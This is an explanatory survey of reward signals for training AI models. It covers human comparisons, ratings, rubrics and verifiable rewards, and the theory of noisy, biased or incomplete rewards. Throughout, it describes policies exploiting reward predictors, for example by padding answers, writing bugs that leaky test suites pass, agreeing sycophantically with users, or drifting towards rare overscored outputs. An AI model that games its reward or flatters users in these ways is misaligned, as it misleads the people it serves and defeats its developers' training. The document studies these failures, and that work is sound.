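# Subjective ratings and objective criteria as reward signals for training AI models

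## Reward predictors and the kinds of human judgement they learn from

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds that earned high rewards. In a game of Pong, the reward follows from the rules. There are no such rules when someone asks a chatbot to explain a contract, so developers have to build a source of reward. They can base it on people's opinions of the answers, often a single overall judgement of, say, how helpful an answer is, or on stated requirements, some of which a program can check. Whether the requirements are more objective than the opinions, and whether they train better models, depends a good deal on what "objective" and "better" mean.

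### Learning a reward from comparisons

People are far too slow to score every attempt a learning system makes, since it may need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour. They then fitted a second model, called the reward predictor or reward model, to those judgements and used it to score the rest. The model being trained is called the policy.

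The method runs as a loop. The policy acts, in this case by playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The system shows a person pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The system then fits the predictor's scores to the choices people have made so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the predicted score. The changed policy produces new clips for people to compare.

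The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the predictor's score for clip A. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The gap is 1.2 and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 77%. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.26 (−log 0.77). If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether the clip was any good. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the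 predicted probability below 95% however wide the gap.

This worked with surprisingly little human effort. On eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward formula, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the formula itself. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a formula, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that each run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour, so reducing the labour further would have saved little money.

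In a robotics task with a four-legged robot called Ant, feedback from human raters worked better than feedback from a synthetic judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. This was apparently because the instructions told the raters to prefer clips where the robot was "standing upright", which gave them an explicit criterion within an overall choice. The result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

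The reward predictor needs new human comparisons throughout the policy's training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to maximise that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language, alternating between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining. Labellers compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after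 correcting for length.

### Pushing on the score

There are two common ways to use a trained predictor. The simpler is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the predictor scores each one, and the user gets the top answer, with no change to the policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the answers of WebGPT, a web-browsing question-answering model, and that best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, perhaps because it let the model visit many more websites.

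The other way is to train the policy on the scores, which changes the model for good and can push much harder. Here developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives that answer, π_start(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how much drift costs. If training has made an answer 20 times likelier than before, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer has to earn 0.3 extra points just to break even. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer.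 It also keeps it near the sort of text the predictor saw when it learned, which matters because a predictor's scores on unfamiliar text may mean very little.

KL divergence also puts best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning on one scale. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses to measure how strongly selection optimises for reward. Best-of-4 is about 0.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and best-of-64 about 3.2. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same divergence.

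That fall in true quality is an example of Goodhart's law, from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later wording that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* credits to Hoskin in 1996. A reward predictor is a proxy for what people would say, and training turns it into a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed the resulting decline, which researchers call overoptimisation, when they trained policies against an early version of their predictor with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asked labellers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the predicted score and the labellers' preferences moved in opposite directions.

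There is more than one way for it to come about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes over a list of four from Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the top scorers partly picks lucky errors. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom can't play.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
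- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal without producing it. Careful answers may tend to run long, but padding an answer doesn't make it careful.
- Adversarial: some other agent, with aims of its own, exploits the proxy.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point, a remedy mainly for the extremal case, may help less than it seems to. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance from the start, but did not measurably raise the "gold" score that stood in for true quality. A lot therefore depends on the proxy itself and what it was trained on.

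### From a thumb to a unit test

A user might ask a chatbot, "My train leaves at 14:35 and takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When do I get in? Also write a text to my sister, who expects me at five." The correct arrival time is 17:25, and a decent answer includes a short text telling the sister that the user will be late. Developers could turn the chatbot's answer into a training signal in at least seven ways.

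| Signal | Question about the answer | What training receives |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | Good or bad? | One bit |
| Helpfulness score | How helpful is this, from 1 to 5? | One of five numbers |
| Pairwise choice | Is this answer better than that one? | One bit about two answers |
| Attribute score | How polite is the message, from 1 to 5? | One number for one quality |
| Yes/no criterion | Does the message give the new arrival time? | One bit about one requirement |
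| Rubric | Right time (5 points)? New time in the message (3)? Apology (1)? Under 30 words (1)? | A weighted total |
| Known answer | Does the stated time equal 17:25? | Pass or fail, from a program |

The first three are all overall ratings, but the choice among them matters. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores in the robotics tasks; in the Atari games, neither was consistently better. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues for rating single clips instead, because a pairwise choice carries only one bit of information, does not show how much better the winner is, and does not let a rater report that both options are bad. Participants found rating single clips less demanding and less frustrating than comparing pairs,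 and policies trained on ratings could do better than policies trained on comparisons, although too many or too few rating levels hurt performance.

Many ratings fall between an overall score and an objective criterion. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, as well as overall quality. The grading prompt in *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes each band of its usefulness scale, such as 9 to 10 for an answer that "fully solves the problem" and 6 to 8 for one that helps but lacks detail or accuracy. These descriptions narrow the question, but the grader still has to judge whether the problem is solved.

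The approach at the bottom of the table uses no reward predictor. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave it its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy receives a fixed reward (10 points in that project) if a program finds the answer correct and nothing otherwise, and the drift penalty still applies. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. For code, the equivalent is a unit test, a small program that runs the submitted code and compares its output with the expected output.

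The gains were narrow. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Overoptimisation also occurred here, as average scores usually dropped when the policy moved further from its starting point. Gains do not always come from the checking, either. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards did as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math.

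Developers also had a practical reason to score answers with programs, since models in training can exploit learned reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had seen this happen in large runs, so it left learned reward models out of the reasoning training for its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture: fixed rules for maths and code, a reward model to judge whether a free-form answer matches a reference, and the same reward model without a reference for creative writing.

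*RubricHub* (2026) presents rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks that have no known solution to check answers against. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) groups constitutions, written principles and checklists with rubrics. A program can also check some of a rubric's items. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the target, and a program then compares that value with the target, so an answer of 2/3 passes when the target is 4/6.

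### Four things "objective" can mean

People in the field use "objective" in several senses at once when they describe reward signals. The signals look more objective further down the table, and another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), describes verifiable rewards as eliminating the "subjectivity" of human feedback. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, a philosopher's account of how scientists and others use the term, separates eight senses of it and argues that none reduces to another. Four properties matter for reward signals, and any of them can hold without the others: raters agree, the question is specific, facts about the world can settle the answer, and a program does the scoring. Three of these are close to senses on Douglas's list.

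Agreement is the one people most often confuse with truth. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve any task that is solvable and easy to verify. The first item on Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable is "objective truth", which the essay defines as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. Agreement and truth coincide for a Sudoku, but they may not for the train question, where five busy raters could all approve "you arrive at 17:15" without doing the sum. Douglas notes that agreement among observers can't rule out a shared illusion. Measured rates of agreement between raters vary a lot with the task.

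Raters can disagree even when a question is specific, because it may establish what they should look at without establishing how they should judge it. "Is the message to the sister warm?" is much narrower than "Is the answer helpful?", but two people could still answer it differently, since a message that seems warm to one may seem gushing to the other.

Some questions have a definite answer that becomes known too late to use as a reward in training. Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Similarly, the user will know by evening whether the sister was annoyed, but no verifier has that information when the reward must be calculated.

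Program scoring is probably the most overrated of the four. A fixed rule gives the same result whoever applies it. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity and points out that it only moves the value judgements into the design of the rule. A word limit is such a rule, and so is ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their learned predictor. On summaries from their best models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also stopped improving quality earlier, and at a much lower level, than selecting by the predictor. A trained reward predictor is itself a program that gives the same answer the same score every time, so even one trained on thumbs-up clicks is as procedurally objective as a multiple-choice exam.

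Even a program that checks answers against the truth may have access to only part of it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a logic task in which a model must either prove that a statement follows from its premises or show that it doesn't. The checker can confirm a valid proof, but when a proof fails, it can't distinguish an honest attempt at a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one. It must therefore give both the same reward, because rewarding them differently would require knowing beforehand whether the statement is provable.

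The claim that objective signals train better models therefore covers at least four hypotheses. If a study finds that rubrics work better, the advantage may come from asking specific questions, in which case the study provides no evidence about checking against the world. Similarly, results for unit tests may not apply to a yes/no criterion that a language model judges.

### What "carries over" would have to mean

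Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained predictors of up to 72 billion parameters on as many as 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and sorted their tests by type. The largest predictor kept improving with more data on tests with a verified right answer, but no predictor did on tests of people's or AI judges' general preferences. The training signal throughout was users' votes, which are about as overall as a rating can be. Only the tests differed, so the result does not count against subjective training signals. If anything, it shows that overall votes can teach a large predictor something about correctness.

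A fair test has to compare signals, and has to fix where the signal is supposed to hold up. There are three places to look, and each gives a separate claim:

A reward predictor trained on explicit or checkable criteria scores answers outside its training data more accurately than one trained on overall ratings.

The second claim is that a policy trained on explicit or checkable criteria improves more in true quality, and can train for longer before overoptimisation sets in, than one trained on overall ratings.

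The third claim is that answers that meet explicit or checkable criteria help users more than answers that get high overall ratings.

A reward predictor can judge nearly every answer in a test set correctly and still be a poor training signal, because training pushes the policy towards answers that the predictor scores too highly. In one summarisation project, a predictor trained on labellers' overall choices between summaries of Reddit posts agreed with labellers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the labellers agreed with one another. Yet policies heavily optimised against an earlier version of that predictor wrote bad summaries.

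OpenAI acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, but sets the issue aside to focus on the mathematics. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to a reader who can't see it. Asking a labeller whether a summary would do that is a different test from quizzing someone who has read only the summary.

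## What theory predicts about noisy, biased and incomplete reward signals

The train question shows four different faults in ratings. One is random error, as when a rater misreads the screen and clicks on the wrong answer. Another is shared bias, since most raters lean towards whichever answer looks more thorough. Raters also differ in taste, with some wanting a warm message to the sister and others a short one. Finally, the ratings can omit something that matters, because hardly anybody works out the arrival time. Collecting more ratings reliably fixes only random error. Most of the mathematical work concerns how the other faults affect a model trained to raise its score, and its results depend on assumptions that may not hold in real training.

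### Random error

Suppose that a fraction p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that each label flips by accident with probability e. The share of labels in favour of A is then

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. A still wins most comparisons, as it would for any e below one half, so with enough labels the predictor will rank the two answers correctly.

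The gaps between scores do shrink, however. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, log[p/(1 − p)], which here falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Large gaps shrink the most. A 99% preference becomes 79%, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, so a glaring fault is scored much like an ordinary one. More labels don't correct this, because they only make the estimate of the distorted gap more precise.

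Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the distortion by changing the loss function, which requires an estimate of the flip rate. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward predictor. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

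where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. At e = 0.2 the first factor is 1.67, which 2.8 times as many comparisons would offset. At e = 0.4 it takes 25 times as many. The proof assumes a simple (log-linear) policy and a starting model whose answers cover the relevant ground.

In practice, predictors can stay fairly accurate even when many of their training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a predictor's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, was 80% when a quarter of the training labels were random, 76% when half were and 72% when three quarters were. It fell to about chance only when all the labels were random.

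Even perfect labels have sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Training uses only the results of M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. The achievable gain in reward then grows roughly as √min(K, log M). Label noise reduces the constant multiplying this expression but doesn't change its form. When the number of labels is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula closely fit their experiments, but these used a 70-billion-parameter reward model both to simulate the raters and to define the true reward, so the simulated raters had no shared bias.

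Programs that check answers also make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier by J, the rate at which it passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Tests that pass 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones have a J of 0.6. If both kinds of mistake occur at rate e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for flipped labels. The paper's theory predicts that training eliminates wrong answers whenever J is above zero, with noise only slowing this down, and that wrong answers come to dominate when J is below zero. Training a small model to write Python under artificial noise produced the predicted switch at J = 0.

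This result is very forgiving, but it requires wrong answers to be about equally likely to pass. If correct programs pass 90% of the time and programs with one particular bug always pass, the policy earns more reward by writing the bug, even if J averaged over all wrong programs is well above zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training on test suites with naturally occurring gaps. As Rad and colleagues' model predicts, wrongly accepted programs did not become more common on average. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, which were concentrated on predictable tasks.

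### Shared bias

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3 log-odds, but raters give B a bonus of 0.5 for being longer. A's net advantage is then −0.2, so only 45% of raters choose it. A majority vote among 11 raters picks the worse answer about 63% of the time. This rises to 84% with 101 raters and 99.9% with 1,001, because adding raters averages out random noise but not the bias they share.

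A systematic error has this effect only if it favours some answers over others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found accuracy almost unchanged when the labels had systematic calibration errors. Not every rater has to share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose shared working conditions push their judgements in one direction on certain prompts. In its example, the preference rate moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and a predictor that fits the data well will learn 0.53.

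Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how raters' shared bias towards answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief passes from the labels to the policy. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so scarce data can't explain any failure. The trained policy agrees more often than the starting model if agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's highly rewarded answers. When optimisation is light and preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

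Strong preferences count for more in an average of log-odds, so a few of them can outweigh weak preferences in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and prefer correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of agreement is about −0.11, so training makes the policy agree less, even though raters favour agreement in most pairs.

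Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the user. They generated 64 answers of each kind for each of many prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so the problem comes from the reward rather than from selection itself.

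A reward from a unit test or proof checker could also be biased, but Shapira and colleagues class that as a failure of specification. Someone wrote the check badly and could in principle fix it, whereas a predictor that has learned the raters' bias is correctly predicting their ratings. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because people who share a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it. If so, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a worse source than third-party labels in this respect.

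### Selecting on a biased score

The damage from a bias is easy to calculate for best-of-n selection. Suppose each answer has a quality q and an amount of style s, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's score is q + bs, where b is the weight on style.

Write m for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for n = 16. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the winner's score averages m√(1 + b²). Quality supplies a share 1/(1 + b²) of the variance in scores and, on average, the same share of the winner's score. The winner's expected quality is therefore

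m / √(1 + b²)

With b = 1 and 16 answers, this is 1.25, compared with 1.77 without the bias. The bias reduces the gain from selection, but the gain still grows with n.

The picture changes if style does harm, for instance because padding takes time to read. Let the true value of an answer be q − cs. The winner's expected style is bm/√(1 + b²), so its expected value is

m(1 − bc) / √(1 + b²)

| Weight on style (b) | Cost of style (c) | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
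|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.46 | −0.79 | −1.05 |

When bc is greater than 1, choosing from more answers gives a worse result. Random error can't cause this by itself, because it has the same effect as style that doesn't make an answer worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general result for a goal and an error that are normally distributed and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. They call this the benign case. Their condition excludes every combination with bc above 1, including the bottom row of the table.

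Stiennon and colleagues saw summaries improve and then get worse, and neither version reproduces this. In the table, value either rises with n or falls from the start. It might peak in the middle if the harm from style grows faster than style itself, since only heavy padding does damage, or if the errors behave differently at the extremes.

### Rare errors with large consequences

Selecting on a noisy score is safer when the errors are normally distributed, because huge errors almost never occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when huge errors are more common. It models the proxy score as true utility plus an error, and distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

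Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t². One answer in a million then gets more than 1,000 undeserved points. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to its average score, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.08 nats. Producing answers with errors above 10,000 points 0.1% of the time also adds at least 10 points, but with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal distribution by 10 would require 50 nats.

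With heavy-tailed errors, a drift penalty does not guarantee that true utility improves, because some policies earn enormous scores with no gain in utility while staying very close to the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is itself light-tailed with no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

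Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. A search for high-scoring text turned up only strings so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. In theory, light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality shouldn't produce overoptimisation, but it does occur in experiments, so they suspect that the errors aren't independent. For example, a predictor might judge very good and very bad answers exactly but be noisy about middling ones, though right about them on average. Hard selection on its scores would then mostly find middling answers whose errors had raised their scores.

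In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which applies. But when the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail can be worse than a heavier one. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter.

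A reward predictor's low average error on its training data offers little protection against a poor policy. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 1 point and the predictor scores them correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is worthless and scores 11. The average error on the starting model's answers is about 0.001 points, which would look nearly perfect in a test. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales. At β = 1, the worthless answers become about 22,000 times likelier relative to the ordinary ones and make up 69% of the output. The average true value falls from about 1 to 0.31. This shortfall from the best achievable value, called regret, is about 0.69, hundreds of times the predictor's average error.

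*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar two-point example, in which the reward looks predictive in training but training lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a reward error at a single state is enough to produce a bad policy. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. The best policy under that proxy stays on the stepping stone, because going for the goal would commit it to a very long stretch away from it.

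These constructed cases prove that an accurate predictor can fail badly, but they don't show how often this happens. They also help explain why Christiano and colleagues needed fresh comparisons throughout training. Once the worthless answers make up most of the output, raters comparing new samples will see them and mark them down.

### Differences of taste

Careful, unbiased raters can still produce a misleading reward if they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the predictor's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had.

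Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users get 1 point of benefit from other content and none from grant information, while 20% get 10 points from grant information and none from other content. Grant information is then worth 2 points on average and the other content 0.8. But 80% of the votes go to the other content, and the predictor learns that it is better by 1.39 log-odds, because the votes don't record how much each user benefits.

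Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry predictor ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a predictor flexible enough to fit any set of scores. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden part of each person's utility is well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every answer. Otherwise the two rankings may differ, and the paper shows that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Fitting numerical utilities by least squares would recover it, which favors collecting scores over choices, provided that people use the scale in comparable ways. However, comparisons ignore the strength of preferences, and this keeps a few people with extreme preferences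 from dominating the result.

Hidden context can also come from mixing criteria, as overall ratings do. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained predictors on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The harmlessness predictor scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the helpfulness predictor in 52.4% and the combined one in 25.1%. But the harmlessness predictor was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so keeping only one criterion does not solve the problem. The researchers also proposed a method that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Using the low end of that range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

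*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility can be lost when users' tastes differ. It compares the best achievable average with the average a method achieves in the worst case, again with unlimited comparisons. The paper assumes that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of that user's own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Even if users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, for some populations any method that gets one comparison per user reaches only about 40% of the best average. The standard method can do far worse when a drift limit applies, with losses that grow exponentially as users' choices become more consistent. An alternative method, which looks for a policy that no rival would beat in head-to-head votes, keeps the loss close to the unavoidable minimum. These are worst cases, and typical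 populations may lose much less.

Comparisons that record which response is better, but not by how much, lose information that matters even when all the preferences come from one person. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another that is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the winners of such comparisons can always pick the best available model.

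Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer, which took them roughly 6 to 10% longer. Training on over 25,000 of these judgements cut the error in predicting new ones by 56% compared with training on choices alone. That comparison favours the method, because only one of the two models had been trained on the kind of judgement being predicted, but the method also improved results on outside benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Stated willingness to pay is highly subjective, so the signal improved here without becoming more objective.

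### What the signal leaves out

In every case so far, the proxy contains some error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a proxy can do unlimited damage even when it contains no error. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an AI system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them but measures those perfectly. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another.

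One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four values, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The system's proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
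|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Unlike the example with quality and style, this one has a peak. Early on, optimizing the proxy moves resources to where they were scarce. Later, it takes the last resources away from attributes the proxy doesn't measure.

The general theorem is harsher. Optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes utility below any given level. The theorem requires that utility and resource use both rise with every attribute, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that optimisation continues to its limit. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second requirement. Chatbot training stops long before any such limit, so people may see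 only the early rise in utility. The theorem also doesn't apply where the omitted qualities don't compete with the measured ones, as when getting the arrival time right in a message to one's sister doesn't make the message any colder.

Where the listed and omitted attributes do compete, measuring the listed ones more accurately won't help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them, or updating the proxy as the world changes. If the system changes things slowly and wastes nothing, a person who keeps switching the proxy to whatever now matters most can keep improving the outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes, compatibly but through a different argument, that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying its reward.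 Under suitable conditions, though, even a crude proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

Overall ratings also leave things out. A rater can respond to any quality of an answer, including those no rubric's author thought of, but only if the rater notices it. If nobody calculates the arrival time, the rating leaves it out, just as the recommender's proxy leaves out the community's well-being.

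### What follows for each kind of signal

For thumbs ratings and pairwise choices, theory predicts that adding raters will remove random error but no other kind. The policy will show more of the raters' shared bias as training optimizes harder for the reward, and minorities with strong needs will lose out. A reward predictor with no upper limit on its scores can also make rare, extreme errors. Numerical ratings can record how strongly raters feel, which choices do not. These ratings are also bounded, although the scores of a predictor trained on them may not be.

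Narrow criteria should reduce hidden context, because raters who answer the same question can't be weighing different things. They don't correct a bias in how people or models judge that question. Rubric weights restore some information about the strength of preferences, but those preferences are the rubric writer's. When a program checks the answers, random mistakes should mostly slow training down, and a pass/fail reward rules out heavy tails. The main dangers are requirements the program doesn't check and particular wrong answers that always pass.

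Whether explicit criteria beat overall ratings therefore depends on which fault is larger, and the example with quality and style can put a number on that. Suppose a flawless checklist covers a fraction f of the variation in quality and misses the rest, which is independent of what it covers. The best of n answers by the checklist has an expected quality of m√f, against m/√(1 + b²) for the overall rating. The checklist wins if

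f > 1 / (1 + b²)

If style counts half as much as quality in the overall rating, the checklist has to cover 80% of what makes answers good to match the rating as a reward signal. It has to cover 50% if style counts as much as quality, and 20% if style counts twice as much. The threshold is higher if improving the listed qualities comes at the expense of the unlisted ones, and lower if the style that raters reward does harm.

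## How consistently people judge answers, and what sways them

Adding raters, improving the instructions and changing the question fix different problems, so the right choice depends partly on how much of the disagreement in real ratings is random error and how much is differing taste. Most studies report only how often raters agree, which can't reveal a bias they all share.

### Reading an agreement figure

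The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time, and chance agreement is far higher on a question that raters nearly always answer "no".

Suppose two raters check 100 answers for harmful content. Each flags five, but they have only two in common. They agree on 94 answers, which sounds impressive until one works out that flagging five at random would have given about 90.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

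κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.37. Two raters who agree on 73% of choices between two equally popular options have a kappa of 0.46, which is a better result despite the lower raw agreement. For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a four-point gap 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

Chance-corrected measures can't be compared with one another either. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives the two harm raters 0.93 instead of 0.37.

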